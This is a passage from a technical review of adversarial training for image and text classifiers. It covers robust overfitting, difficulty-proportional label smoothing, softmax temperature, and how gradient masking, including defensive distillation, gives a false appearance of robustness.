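where σ² measures how unpredictable the labels are given the images, h measures how far an attack can move the output of a network that fits the data this well, and C is the training loss under attack. A network that drives C towards zero on unpredictable labels must therefore be steep somewhere. Nobody can compute the constant exactly for a modern network, so the team estimated upper bounds for ResNet-18s at 8/255. They got about 145,000 after training on the easiest 10,000 images, 936,000 for a random 10,000 and 5.7 million for the hardest. The ordering agrees with the theory, but a high ceiling on a quantity doesn't prove that the quantity itself is high.

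### Successful remedies go easy on hard images

Several methods reduced robust overfitting before anyone had a good explanation of why. Liu and colleagues reran two of them and looked at how each treated images of different difficulty.

Instance-adaptive adversarial training, which Balaji, Goldstein and Hoffman proposed in 2019, gives each image its own perturbation budget. The budget moves in steps of 1.9/255, going up if the network still classifies the image correctly at the higher budget and down if it fails at the current one. In the rerun, an image's budget had a correlation of 0.884 with how easy the image was. Hard images ended up with weak attacks, much as they do in Friendly Adversarial Training.

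Self-adaptive training, from Huang, Zhang and Zhang in 2020, changes the labels. After a warm-up period, each image has a target t that starts as its ordinary label and moves towards the network's own opinion in every epoch:

t ← ρ · t + (1 − ρ) · p

where p holds the network's probabilities for the unaltered image. The loss has the form of TRADES, with t in place of the label. Each image also counts in proportion to the largest entry of its target.

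If ρ = 0.9 and the network keeps giving a cat photograph 10% for "cat" and 90% for "dog", the target for "cat" falls from 100% to 91% after one epoch and to 49% after eight. From then on the network is learning to call the animal a dog. The largest entry of the target is then 51%, so the photograph counts about half as much as an easy one. This is sensible if the label was wrong, but less so if the photograph shows an unusual cat. In the rerun, the network's accuracy on the hardest images was much higher measured against the adapted targets than against the true labels, while on easy images the two were nearly equal.

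TRADES includes a milder version of this. It pulls the model's prediction on an attacked image towards its prediction on the unaltered image, which is often also wrong when the image is hard.

The team also tested sparing the hard images separately, because the earlier results don't prove that this is why the methods work. They started from a low-compute form of adversarial training that takes one PGD step per image and stores the perturbation for the next epoch. Weighting each image by the probability that the network gave its true class under attack raised robust accuracy under AutoAttack from a published 44.48% to 46.15%. Adaptive targets, which combine 10% true label with 90% running average of the network's predictions, raised it to 51.17%. In another test, they fine-tuned a robust CIFAR-10 network for five epochs with 500,000 extra images. Plain adversarial training reached 55.49%,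 and the weighting raised that to 56.41%.

The weighting doesn't transfer to ordinary PGD training from scratch. When Lee and colleagues tried it with the original code, the network ended with 25.91% clean accuracy. Perhaps when a network misclassifies most images at the start, nearly all the weight goes to the few it classifies correctly. The adaptive targets did transfer and performed about as well as self-adaptive training.

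### Dropping the hardest images

Lee and colleagues tested removal directly by training a WideResNet-28-10 on all of CIFAR-10 for 90 epochs, then removing some of the images and training for 20 more. They first cut the learning rate at epoch 100. This reverses the order of a curriculum, since hard images are left out at the end of training rather than the beginning. They measured robustness with Adaptive Auto Attack (A³), a strong attack that adapts its random starting points to the model.

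| Training images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (A³) |
|---|---|---|
| All 50,000 | 87.19% | 51.80% |
| Without the 10,000 easiest | 87.27% | 49.71% |
| Without the 10,000 hardest | 84.70% | 53.36% |

Removing the hardest fifth of the training data raised robust accuracy by one and a half points, though it lowered clean accuracy by two and a half. Removing that much data normally hurts, and removing the easiest fifth lowered robust accuracy by two points. These figures come from the best checkpoint of each run, so the improvement is not just the familiar gain from early stopping.

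Dropping hard examples helped only up to a point. Robust accuracy was 52.56% when the team dropped the hardest 10% and 53.36% at 20%, but it declined when they dropped more. The effect also depended on the perturbation budget. Dropping 10% raised robust accuracy by 0.8 points at 8/255 and 0.7 at 4/255, but lowered it by 0.3 points at 2/255. Removing hard examples also did not eliminate the need for early stopping. In a separate experiment, the team left out the 5,000 hardest images from the beginning and trained to the end. Final robust accuracy rose from 46.07% to 48.81%, which is still three points below the best checkpoint of an ordinary run on all the images.

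A more serious problem is that the hardest images come disproportionately from a few classes, so removing them changes the mix of classes as well as the difficulty. Lee and colleagues checked this with TRADES, which had 54.08% robust accuracy on the full data. Removing the hardest 10% overall raised it to 54.64%, but removing the hardest 10% of each class raised it to only 54.22%. With each of three other measures of difficulty, the class-balanced removal lowered accuracy slightly, by at most about 0.1 points from the full-data baseline. Much of the small gain from pruning may therefore come from the changed class mix. The results also fit Lee and colleagues' explanation, which is that the damaging images are concentrated in certain classes and balanced removal leaves some of them in.

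EasyCore, a method published in October 2025, also favours easy data but identifies it by input-gradient norm, the size of the loss's gradient with respect to the image. By the chain rule, that gradient combines the network's error with the steepness of its scores, so it can be small because the network is confidently right or because its scores barely change around that image. This measure of easiness is therefore closer to smoothness than a count of mistakes is. However, Yu and colleagues had traced robust overfitting to images with small losses in 2022, which suggests that easy images may not be the ones to keep.

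### The feature model and its missing step

Part of Lee and colleagues' explanation for why an attack makes a hard image more harmful is a calculation for a linear classifier, where an image's effect on the weights is roughly proportional to the probability of the wrong class. If an easy image has a margin of 4 and a hard one a margin of 1, an attack that lowers both by 1 raises the easy image's effect from 2% to 5% of its maximum and the hard image's from 27% to 50%. On CIFAR-10, the average error on hard images also grew markedly with the training budget, while the error on easy ones changed little.

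The rest of the answer is a model of what the two kinds of image contain. It has one robust feature, many weak features and a memorisation feature, which represents whatever is specific to an individual hard image. The table gives their average values for an input with label +1. Every nonzero entry also has noise of variance 1.

| Feature | Ordinary example | Hard example in training | Unseen hard example |
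|---|---|---|---|
| Robust | η | 0 | 0 |
| Each weak feature | βη | βη | βη |
| Memorisation | 0 | η | βη |

The attacker can shift each feature by ε, with βη < ε < η. This shift is large enough to reverse a weak feature on average, but not the robust one. A classifier trained adversarially on m ordinary and n hard examples gives the weak features no weight and divides its weight between the robust and memorisation features in the ratio m to n.

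From this, Lee and colleagues conclude in Theorem 6 that both clean and robust accuracy on ordinary test examples fall as n grows. The proof, however, assumes that the classifier has a nonzero bias b, a constant added to its score. An ordinary example has no memorisation feature, so its score is the robust weight times the robust feature, plus b. More hard examples shrink the robust weight, which makes b larger relative to the rest of the score. If b is zero, the size of the weight doesn't matter, because multiplying a score by a positive number never changes its sign. Accuracy under attack is then Φ(η − ε) for every n. The two classes are mirror images and equally common, so zero is the natural value for b, and nothing in the training problem favours another value. Theorem 7, which covers hard test examples, needs the same assumption.

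The idea behind the theorem can survive without a bias. The repair that follows is not in the paper. In Lee and colleagues' formula for ordinary examples, the attacker shifts only the robust feature. Suppose the attacker can also shift the memorisation feature away from zero. Each unit of memorisation weight then gives the attack something extra to push on, and robust accuracy becomes

Φ(η − ε · (1 + n/m))

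With η = 2 and ε = 1, this gives:

| Share of hard examples | Memorisation weight ÷ robust weight | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | Φ(1) = 84% |
| 10% | 1/9 | Φ(0.89) = 81% |
| 20% | 1/4 | Φ(0.75) = 77% |

Clean accuracy on ordinary examples stays at Φ(2) = 98% throughout. In this version, hard examples are harmful because the classifier learns to rely on a feature that carries no information about ordinary examples and that an attacker can set at will.

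Both versions still assume that hard examples contain no robust features, which already implies that removing all of them is always best for robustness. Lee and colleagues offer three kinds of evidence for this assumption.

They trained one network with the 5,000 hardest images and another without them. Under attack, the first classified up to 100% of those images correctly and the second 0%. But the team had chosen these images because networks keep getting them wrong, so a network that had never seen them could be expected to score near 0%.

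Training on only the hardest 10,000 images is more informative. Ordinary training on them gave 77.60% clean accuracy, almost as good as the 78.46% from the easiest 10,000. Adversarial training on them gave 19.92% clean and 8.68% robust accuracy, compared with 61.63% and 39.56% for the easiest 10,000. A network that gave every image the same label would score 10% on both measures, so this one had learned something about the classes, but attacks pushed its accuracy below that level. At a budget of 2/255, however, training on the hard images alone gave 22.54% robust accuracy, so they contain features that withstand a small attack.

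The team also gave the 5,000 hardest images random labels. Robust accuracy at the end of training fell only from 46.07% to 45.67%, although clean accuracy fell by more than four points. Random labels on the easiest 5,000 images made robust accuracy decline steadily through training. The true labels of the hardest images evidently contribute little to robustness. This stops being true further down the ranking, as the reversal beyond 20% shows, and Lee and colleagues accept that real images don't divide neatly into ordinary and hard.

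### Softening labels in proportion to difficulty

Since no clear line separates the harmful images from the useful ones, Lee and colleagues prefer to keep them all and ask for less confidence on the hard ones. Their method, difficulty-proportional label smoothing, works like this:

1. Run adversarial training as usual for 90 epochs. In each epoch, note which unaltered training images the network gets wrong.
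2. Rescale each image's number of mistakes to a score s between 0, for the fewest, and 1, for the most.
3. Replace the 100% in each label by 1 − (1 − λ) · s, and divide the remainder equally among the other classes.
4. Continue adversarial training with the new labels.

The constant λ is the probability that the hardest image's label gives to the correct class, and it is 0.5 for CIFAR-10. An image halfway up the difficulty scale gets 75% for the correct class and about 2.8% for each of the other nine. Most CIFAR-10 images are easy enough to keep nearly all the probability on the correct class, and the average is about 90%.

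With a softened label, the network can still learn from a hard image, but it does not lower its loss by becoming certain about it. Cross-entropy loss keeps falling as the margin grows when the label is 100%, but with a label of 75%, it is lowest when the network also gives the class 75%. In a ten-class problem, that means a margin of log 27, or about 3.3. For the hardest image, the best margin is log 9, or about 2.2.

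Lee and colleagues also offer a theorem that the best amount of smoothing is proportional to difficulty, but the proof doesn't establish this. It minimises an expression that is linear in the label values, each of which must lie between 0.5 and 1, so the best value is at one end of that range. In the two-class model, the best label would therefore be 1 for examples with more robust than memorisation content and 0.5 for the rest. A label of 0.5 has no influence on the weights in that model, so this result supports pruning at a sharp threshold. The proportional rule is better understood as a hedge for when the threshold is unknown, and the evidence for it is experimental.

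Those are fairly good. The table shows clean accuracy, then robust accuracy under A³, in per cent, for PGD training at 8/255. Uniform smoothing softens every image's label by the same amount, which on CIFAR-10 is nearly the average amount in the proportional version. STL-10 is a small dataset of larger photographs.

| Dataset | Plain | Hardest 10% dropped | Uniform smoothing | Proportional smoothing |
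|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 87.19 / 51.80 | 86.44 / 52.56 | 86.96 / 51.99 | 87.13 / 54.03 |
| CIFAR-100 | 62.88 / 27.36 | 62.28 / 28.05 | 63.02 / 27.67 | 62.95 / 29.33 |
| SVHN | 92.96 / 35.20 | 92.68 / 40.87 | 92.65 / 38.44 | 92.94 / 42.01 |
| STL-10 | 66.95 / 33.12 | 66.75 / 33.15 | 66.90 / 32.05 | 66.16 / 34.75 |

On CIFAR-10, proportional smoothing gained 2.2 points of robust accuracy with almost no loss in clean accuracy. Uniform smoothing, which softens every label a little, gained only 0.2 points, so it matters which images get the soft labels. Giving hard images less weight in proportion to their difficulty, while leaving their labels intact, gave 53.20% robust and 86.10% clean accuracy, both lower than with proportional smoothing. With PGD training, proportional smoothing helped the difficult classes most, raising robust accuracy from 35.98% to 39.44% on the five hardest classes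 of CIFAR-10 and from 67.62% to 68.66% on the five easiest. With TRADES, however, the five hardest classes gained only 0.6 points.

Soft labels hold down the scores, so there is reason to suspect gradient masking. The suspicion was justified on SVHN, where robust accuracy rose from 52.88% to 76.53% under PGD but by only seven points under A³. Lee and colleagues also note the resemblance to masking. On CIFAR-10, the gain was no larger under PGD than under A³, and it was one point under RayS, an attack that uses only the predicted class and no gradients.

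The method isn't very sensitive to its settings. Values of λ from 0.1 to 0.7 all gave between 53.17% and 54.29% on CIFAR-10. Computing the difficulties in advance and using the soft labels from the first epoch gave 53.69%, so it makes little difference when softening begins.

The gain is smaller on stronger baselines, though. With TRADES it was 1.1 points. With adversarial weight perturbation, which also trains against small worst-case changes to the network's weights, robust accuracy rose from 55.54% to 56.09% and clean accuracy fell by 0.4 points. These methods probably already suppress some of the same memorisation. Without repeated runs, it is hard to know how much of the half-point gain is noise.

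Lee and colleagues also compared their method, proportional smoothing, with self-adaptive training over 200 epochs on CIFAR-10. Robust accuracy under the A³ attack was 51.80% with plain PGD training, 52.94% with self-adaptive training and 53.98% with proportional smoothing. Self-adaptive training had slightly higher clean accuracy, at 86.94% compared with 86.17%. If the network keeps getting an image wrong, self-adaptive training can move the image's label to another class, while proportional smoothing sets the label once and, with λ at 0.5, always gives the true class the highest probability.

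### A teacher that softens the labels

Proportional smoothing spreads the remainder of a label evenly across the other classes, even though a blurry cat looks more like a dog than a lorry. In *Annealing Self-Distillation Rectification Improves Adversarial Training*, Wu, Wang and Chen (2024) use a second copy of the network to set how the remainder is divided. They had found that adversarially trained networks tend to have low confidence when they are wrong, whereas ordinary networks are often confident in their mistakes. Training on labels of 100% pushes a robust network to be more confident than it should be.

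The second copy, the teacher, has weights that are a running average of the network's weights during training. For each image, the method divides the teacher's scores by a temperature T and applies the softmax, which gives probabilities q. It then mixes these with the original label:

μᵢ = μ − (q_max − q_y), clipped to between 0 and 1

target = μᵢ · q + (1 − μᵢ) · label

Here q_max is the teacher's highest probability and q_y is its probability for the true class. T starts high so that an untrained teacher's probabilities carry almost no information about the classes, then falls during training. On CIFAR, μ rises from 0.7 to 0.95 as the teacher becomes more reliable. Both the attack and the weight update use the resulting target.

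If μ is 0.8 and the teacher rates a cat photograph 30% "cat" and 60% "dog", then μᵢ is 0.5 and the target is 65% "cat" and 30% "dog". For an easy photograph that the teacher rates 90% "cat", μᵢ stays at 0.8 and the target is 92% "cat". Hard images thus get softer labels without anyone counting mistakes, and the correction to μ guarantees that the true class keeps the highest probability.

Wu and colleagues report AutoAttack results for both the best and the final checkpoint of a ResNet-18 trained with PGD at 8/255. TinyImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes.

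| Dataset | Plain, best | Plain, final | Softened, best | Softened, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 48.81% | 43.19% | 50.38% | 47.18% |
| CIFAR-100 | 24.95% | 19.66% | 26.87% | 24.23% |
| TinyImageNet | 18.06% | 15.86% | 19.46% | 18.83% |

Softened labels raised robust accuracy by three to five points at the end of training. When both runs were stopped early, the gain was 1.4 to 1.9 points, with clean accuracy about the same on CIFAR and two points higher on TinyImageNet. On both CIFAR datasets, plain training with early stopping still did better than softened labels without it. These gains are consistent with the case against hard examples, but they can't be attributed to hard examples alone because the method also softens the labels of easy images.

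## The case for a high softmax temperature

Wu and colleagues apply a high temperature to a teacher that produces soft labels. A simpler method is to divide the network's own scores by a temperature T during training. At first, hard examples then influence the network about as much as easy ones do, and the method doesn't require ranking images, weakening attacks or rewriting labels. *Exploring the Impact of Temperature Scaling in Softmax* (Xuan, Yang and Li, 2025) compares the effect to a curriculum, which is partly right. It also reports that a high temperature raised an ordinary network's accuracy under PGD from 0% to 94%, but that increase comes from gradient masking.

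### How temperature changes an example's pull

Let pᵢ be the probabilities that the softmax gives once every score has been divided by T. The loss is still −log p_y, but its slope is now −(1 − p_y)/T with respect to the true class's score and pᵢ/T with respect to any other score. Training therefore raises the true class's score and lowers the others, each in proportion to the error in its probability. With two classes only the margin m matters. The loss is log(1 + exp(−m/T)), and its slope with respect to m has the size

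(1/T) · σ(−m/T), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x))

We call this the example's pull on the network. The table compares an easy example, which the network gets right with a margin of 4, and a hard one, which it gets wrong with a margin of −2. In the last row, both margins are ten times as large.

| T | Easy margin | Hard margin | Easy pull | Hard pull | Hard ÷ easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | −2 | 0.018 | 0.881 | 49 |
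| 10 | 4 | −2 | 0.040 | 0.055 | 1.4 |
| 10 | 40 | −20 | 0.0018 | 0.088 | 49 |

At the usual temperature of 1, the hard example pulls 49 times as strongly as the easy one. Raising T to 10 cuts the hard example's pull to a sixteenth and more than doubles the easy one's, which brings the two much closer.

With more than two classes, temperature also affects how hard training pushes down the score of each wrong class. Suppose a network gives a cat photograph scores of 2 for "cat", 3 for "dog" and −2 for "lorry". Training pushes the "dog" score down 148 times as hard as the "lorry" score at T = 1, but only 1.6 times as hard at T = 10. Xuan and colleagues describe both effects, across images and across classes, as a shift from hard cases to balanced learning.

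### Why hard examples regain their pull

This balance is temporary because cross-entropy keeps falling as margins grow. A network trained at T = 10 therefore tends to raise its scores until they are about ten times as large as they would be at T = 1. The margins of 4 and −2 become 40 and −20, and the hard example again pulls 49 times as strongly as the easy one. So a high temperature delays the emphasis on hard examples but doesn't exclude those examples. The label smoothing that Lee and colleagues use has a more lasting effect, because it makes the loss on a hard image lowest at a moderate margin.

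Agarwala, Pennington and colleagues (2020), in *Temperature check*, found this growth in real networks. They trained image classifiers at many temperatures and measured the scores divided by T. By the end of training, these scaled scores were similar in size almost regardless of the temperature, so the raw scores had grown roughly in proportion to T.

Temperature also leaves the set of possible solutions unchanged. Multiplying the last layer's weights and biases by 10 in any network trained at T = 1 makes all its scores ten times as large, and dividing them by a temperature of 10 restores the original probabilities, loss and decisions. Temperature can therefore matter only by changing which solution training reaches, or how fast. A penalty on large weights complicates this slightly, since the penalty is larger for the network with the larger last layer.

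### Temperature and the pace of learning

Agarwala and colleagues worked out how temperature affects the early part of training, when a network behaves almost like a linear model with fixed features. In this phase, the scaled scores change at a rate proportional to

η / T²

where η is the learning rate. One factor of 1/T comes from the smaller gradient. The other arises because a change of one unit in a raw score changes the scaled score by only 1/T. With the same learning rate, a network therefore learns 100 times more slowly at T = 10 than at T = 1. When the team plotted learning curves against training time multiplied by η/T², the early parts of the curves for different temperatures coincided.

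The ratio between the pull of the hard examples and the pull of the easy ones depends only on the scaled margins, which weakens the analogy between a high temperature and a curriculum. If two linear models start with the same scaled scores, they pass through the same sequence of ratios at T = 1 and T = 10, only at different speeds. The model takes longer to fit the hard examples at T = 10, but it doesn't learn any more from the easy ones in the meantime. Raising the learning rate a hundredfold would cancel the delay.

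Temperature affects when real networks stop behaving like linear models. To reach a scaled margin of 4, a network needs a raw margin of 4 at T = 1 but 40 at T = 10. At the higher temperature, its weights must move further, so its features start to change before it has learned much. At a low temperature, the features may stay nearly fixed throughout training. Agarwala and colleagues expect networks to do best when their features change early. If so, a high temperature could help even if every training example were equally hard.

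Their experiments show that temperature affects final accuracy, but the best value varies widely. For a wide ResNet on CIFAR-10, it was about 0.1 with batch normalisation, which rescales a network's internal values during training, and about 100 without it. On ImageNet, a ResNet-50 with batch normalisation improved from 76.51% to 77.37% at a temperature of about 3.3, slightly better than the 77.17% from uniform label smoothing. These accuracies are all for unperturbed images after ordinary, non-adversarial training. Without batch normalisation, training became unstable at temperatures above 100. The best of ten runs could be very good, but the average was poor.

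### The comparison with a curriculum

Xuan and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 six times at each of three temperatures and measured its test error after every epoch. At T = 50 the error fell faster than at T = 1 or T = 0.5 and ended lower. At T = 0.1, training might not converge. To test whether the learning rate was responsible, they cut it from 0.1 to 0.01. The error then fell at more similar speeds across the three temperatures, but T = 50 still gave the best final result, and all three did worse than with the original rate.

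Xuan and colleagues argue that in the early epochs the network's features are still poor and some of its updates point in the wrong direction. At a low temperature, each update depends mostly on misclassified images and on the highest-scoring wrong class, so a few bad directions can do a lot of harm. A high temperature spreads the influence more evenly across images and classes, which they say agrees with curriculum learning.

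But they didn't record which images the network learned first, compare the temperature with an explicit ordering of the data, or tune the learning rate separately for each temperature. Agarwala and colleagues found that the best learning rate is roughly proportional to T, so a single rate can't suit both T = 0.5 and T = 50. They also found that high temperatures slow early learning, even when each temperature has its best learning rate. The two findings may be compatible, because Agarwala and colleagues measured early speed after 20 weight updates, much less than an epoch, in networks without batch normalisation. Accuracy at that stage did not predict final accuracy.

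The gain in clean accuracy looks real but modest. Accuracy rose from 94.26% at T = 1 to 95.41% at T = 10 on CIFAR-10, and from 74.58% to 78.27% at T = 30 on CIFAR-100. A vision transformer pretrained on a large image collection gained almost nothing, perhaps because it started from good features.

The evidence on unfamiliar images is mixed. Xuan and colleagues found that T = 30 raised accuracy from 72.53% to 74.93% on CIFAR-10 images with added noise, blur and similar damage. *Unpacking Softmax* (2025) reports that networks whose scaled scores start small, as they do at a high temperature, generalise worse to data from outside the training distribution. These networks' scores also vary along fewer independent directions.

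### Why accuracy under PGD rose to 94%

Xuan and colleagues also attacked these networks, which they had trained only on unaltered images. They changed the temperature only in training and set it back to 1 for testing and the attacks. *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness Through Model Optimization on Clean Data*, a thesis by team member Yang (2024), reports further attacks from the same project. The table gives accuracies on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Its last two columns come from the thesis and show results for two parts of AutoAttack, the cross-entropy version of PGD and the gradient-free Square Attack.

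| T in training | Clean | 20-step PGD | C&W | AutoAttack's PGD | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.26% | 0% | 19.19% | 0% | 0.45% |
| 10 | 95.41% | 0.56% | 39.79% | 0.02% | 0.54% |
| 30 | 95.26% | 91.09% | 43.35% | 81.54% | 0.83% |
| 100 | 95.05% | 94.29% | 37.32% | 84.63% | 2.95% |

At T = 100, the network withstood PGD on almost every image it could classify correctly, without any adversarial training. But under Square Attack it classified only 2.95% of the test images correctly, so it had almost no robustness. Athalye and colleagues list this kind of gap between attacks as a warning sign of obfuscated gradients.

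The accuracies in the C&W column are also too high. On the network trained at T = 1, C&W left 19.19% of the images correctly classified, while PGD left none. C&W therefore missed adversarial examples that PGD found, so the rise to 37.32% is weak evidence of greater robustness. An appendix to Yang's thesis gives 35.43% for T = 100 and assigns 37.32% to T = 150, but this small discrepancy doesn't affect the conclusion.

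The cause is the growth in scores. When a two-class network is confidently right, the slope of the loss with respect to the margin m is about exp(−m) at a test temperature of 1. Suppose that at the end of training the scaled margin, which is the raw margin divided by the training temperature T, is 5. At T = 10, the raw margin is 50 and the slope is about 2 × 10⁻²². PGD can still use this gradient because it needs only the sign. At T = 30, the raw margin is 150 and the slope is about 7 × 10⁻⁶⁶. 32-bit arithmetic rounds a number that small to zero, so PGD leaves the image at its starting point. This would explain why accuracy under PGD jumped from 0.56% to 91.09% between T = 10 and T = 30.

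Running the attacks at a temperature of 1 weakens the gradients of these networks, although Xuan and colleagues say it ensures that the gradients "are not attenuated". Dividing the scores by the training temperature restores the gradient without changing the network's decisions. Croce and Hein demonstrated this on a CIFAR-10 defence from 2019. With the original scores, almost every entry of the gradient was exactly zero and PGD failed. Dividing the scores by a constant was enough to give a much more accurate measure of robustness.

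Xuan and colleagues offer a different explanation. They found that at high temperatures, an image's features lie at nearly the same distance from all the wrong classes. PGD would then pull the image towards all of these classes at once and make little progress towards any of them. They also found that the scores hardly changed under attack, but this would also happen if PGD never moved the image.

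They concede that the networks are vulnerable to targeted attacks, which try to make the network choose a particular wrong class. The arithmetic explains this too. A targeted attack lowers the loss for the wrong label, which with two classes is log(1 + exp(m)). At a margin of 150, the slope of this loss is almost exactly 1, so the gradient does not vanish. This vulnerability undermines the claim of robustness, because an attacker can choose a target, and a successful targeted attack still causes a misclassification.

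Yang says the networks have a smoother loss surface because the gradient of the loss with respect to the image is very small. The gradient is small because the probabilities are saturated. The raw scores are much larger than before, and these results don't show that they change more slowly as the image changes.

### Defensive distillation failed for the same reason

Ten years earlier, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, had proposed a defence that also relied on a high training temperature. Defensive distillation works in three steps:

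1. Train a first network at a high temperature.
2. Record the probabilities it gives for each training image.
3. Train a second network on those probabilities at the same temperature, then use it with the temperature set to 1.

On one network, this cut the success rate of an attack from 95% to less than 0.5%. Distillation had also reduced the gradients by a factor of 10³⁰, and Papernot and colleagues attributed the improvement to that reduction. At the time, such small gradients seemed to be an advantage.

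Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, showed that distilled networks still have adversarial examples. They trained networks on handwritten digits and added up the absolute values of each image's scores. The average total was 5.8 for an ordinary network and 482 for one distilled at T = 100. They changed an existing attack to divide the scores by T before computing gradients, and simplified how it chose pixels to alter. The new attack made the distilled network give a chosen wrong answer on 96.4% of images, changing 4.7% of the pixels on average. Against an ordinary network, it succeeded on 86% of images and changed more pixels. The comparison slightly favours the ordinary network, because Carlini and Wagner modified the attack for use on distilled ones, but it shows no benefit from distillation.

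Carlini and Wagner's *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) introduced three new attacks, which succeeded every time on both distilled and undistilled networks. The C&W attack used in later papers comes from this work. *Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017) acknowledges that attackers can evade the original defence and proposes a modified version.

Xuan and colleagues use no first network and no soft labels, but their method enlarges the scores in the same way.

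### What remains after recalibration

A high temperature may still add some real robustness besides the masking. Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, separated the two effects in text classifiers. Attacks on these models replace words or alter characters, searching for changes that lower the probability of the correct class. If the model is almost 100% confident on every text, the attack has little to guide its search.

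The team first produced the illusion on purpose by dividing the scores of a model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative by a very small temperature at test time. This cannot change any decision, yet accuracy under PWWS, a word-replacement attack, rose from 20.42% to 59.29%. They also found that a published form of adversarial training had accidentally produced the illusion. That method rescales gradients to a fixed size during training, which made the model extremely confident. Its accuracy under PWWS was 61.07%.

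To remove the illusion, an attacker can recalibrate the model:

1. Collect some labelled examples and the model's scores for them.
2. Find the temperature that gives the lowest cross-entropy on these examples.
3. Divide the scores by this temperature and run the attack on the rescaled model.
4. Test the resulting texts on the original model.

Recalibration reduced the artificially confident model's accuracy to 20.45%, almost exactly where it had started, and the adversarially trained model's to 23.08%. Recalibration worked less well on models with artificially low confidence. For those, Raina and colleagues searched directly for the temperature at which the attack did the most damage. They recommend including some form of temperature scaling in every robustness test.

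They then trained models at T = 200 and recalibrated them before each attack. The table gives accuracies on the film reviews. The first three attacks replace words, and DeepWordBug alters characters. PGD training on text perturbs the numbers that represent each word.

| Training | Clean | BAE | TextFooler | PWWS | DeepWordBug |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, T = 1 | 88.56% | 32.40% | 18.79% | 21.36% | 21.11% |
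| Ordinary, T = 200 | 87.55% | 35.83% | 26.83% | 31.49% | 35.18% |
| PGD, T = 1 | 88.59% | 33.71% | 17.73% | 25.20% | 25.74% |
| PGD, T = 200 | 87.77% | 34.77% | 24.55% | 31.46% | 31.77% |

The high temperature lowered clean accuracy by about one point and raised accuracy under every attack by 1 to 14 points. Each gain in the table is larger than the spread that Raina and colleagues report for it. When they added DeepWordBug examples to the training data, a high temperature still helped against the other three attacks but slightly lowered accuracy under DeepWordBug.

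This is the best evidence that a high training temperature can make a model more robust, but the reason is less clear. Raina and colleagues suggest that the temperature pushes the scores of different classes further apart, so an attack has a larger gap to close. But multiplying all the scores by a constant also widens the gaps, and it can't make a model more robust by itself because the scores then change proportionately faster as the text changes. They also suggest that the temperature flattens the loss, and they leave a rigorous explanation to later work. They didn't test whether delaying hard examples is responsible. They kept the temperature constant throughout training and mention changing it only as an idea for future work.

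### High temperature in adversarial training

Xuan and colleagues made one attempt to combine a high temperature with adversarial training, on a ResNet-50 and CIFAR-10. Their loss has two terms:

ℓ(f(x)/T, y) + ℓ(f(x + δ), y)

The first term is for the unaltered image and the second for the attacked one. Only the first contains the temperature. They call the results preliminary:

| T | Clean accuracy | 20-step PGD |
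|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 88.98% | 35.93% |
| 1 | 85.67% | 42.63% |
| 10 | 81.71% | 40.95% |
| 30 | 82.62% | 44.96% |
| 50 | 83.75% | 48.61% |
| 70 | 84.28% | 49.16% |
| 100 | 84.27% | 48.53% |

Raising the softmax temperature from T = 1 to T = 70 increased accuracy under PGD by 6.5 points and reduced clean accuracy by 1.4 points. That would be a good trade-off if the gain persisted under stronger attacks. However, raising the temperature doesn't always help, since T = 10 did worse than T = 1 on both measures.

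Even if the gain is real, it doesn't show that reducing the influence of hard examples helps. The temperature applies only to the first term, so it weakens the pull of the unaltered images, while the attacked copy of a hard image keeps its full pull. For an unaltered image with a margin of −2, the pull falls from 0.88 at T = 1 to 0.007 at T = 70. A high temperature therefore brings the loss closer to that of Mądry and colleagues, who trained only on attacked images. Giving the first term a small constant weight might have much the same effect, but Xuan and colleagues don't report that comparison.

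Masking is also possible here, though the second term offers some protection. If the scores became very large, any attacked image that the network got wrong would have an enormous loss, and training would push the scores back down. But *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* (2021) found subtle masking in an adversarial training method that gives training images unequal weights, and the masking was hard to detect without rescaling the scores. Square Attack exposed the masking in the ordinarily trained networks, but neither Xuan and colleagues nor Yang report results from it, or from any other part of AutoAttack, for the adversarially trained ones.

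## The case for training on hard examples

A network learns little from an attack on an image far from the decision boundary, because it still classifies the image correctly under every perturbation within the budget. For an image close to the boundary, a small shift of the boundary can determine whether the attack succeeds. Some researchers therefore concentrate training on images near the boundary, giving them more weight, more attack steps or a stronger penalty. Many of these are the hard images that other methods soften or drop.

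### Limited capacity and boundary examples

In *Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2020), five of the six of whom also worked on Friendly Adversarial Training, argue from capacity, or how much a network can fit. A ResNet-18 easily fits every unaltered training image in CIFAR-10, but in their runs even larger networks still made mistakes on attacked training images after 100 epochs. They attribute these mistakes to the size of the neighbourhood around each image that the network must smooth. With a perturbation limit of 8/255, each of an image's 3,072 colour values can take up to 17 levels, which gives about 10³⁷⁸⁰ altered versions of each image. The training errors suggest that the networks lack the capacity to fit every attacked image. The size of the neighbourhood alone wouldn't show this, since a network that ignores its input gives the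 same answer everywhere.

On this view, adversarial training should leave out the "guarded" images far from the decision boundary and use the model's capacity on the "attackable" ones close to it. Guarded images become more common during training, and Zhang, Zhu and colleagues think having so many of them causes robust overfitting. Yu and colleagues remove low-loss images for a similar reason, while Liu and colleagues take the opposite view and blame the hard images.

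Zhang, Zhu and colleagues argue for giving hard images extra weight, even though cross-entropy already gives them more influence. They argue that a network trained on worst-case perturbations learns to prevent large losses, so the loss alone gives the important images too little emphasis.

Hua, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *BulletTrain*, tested which images need attacking. They sorted each batch into three groups:

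- outliers, which the network gets wrong even without an attack;
- boundary examples, which it gets right until PGD alters them;
- robust examples, which it gets right in both cases.

They then trained a small network on MNIST with a budget of 0.3, left one group unattacked, and varied the number of PGD steps for the other two. The table gives the best result in each case.

| Group left unattacked | Robust accuracy, 100-step PGD |
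|---|---|
| None | 90.6% |
| Boundary examples | below 40% |
| Outliers | about 91.6% |
| Robust examples | 89.2% |

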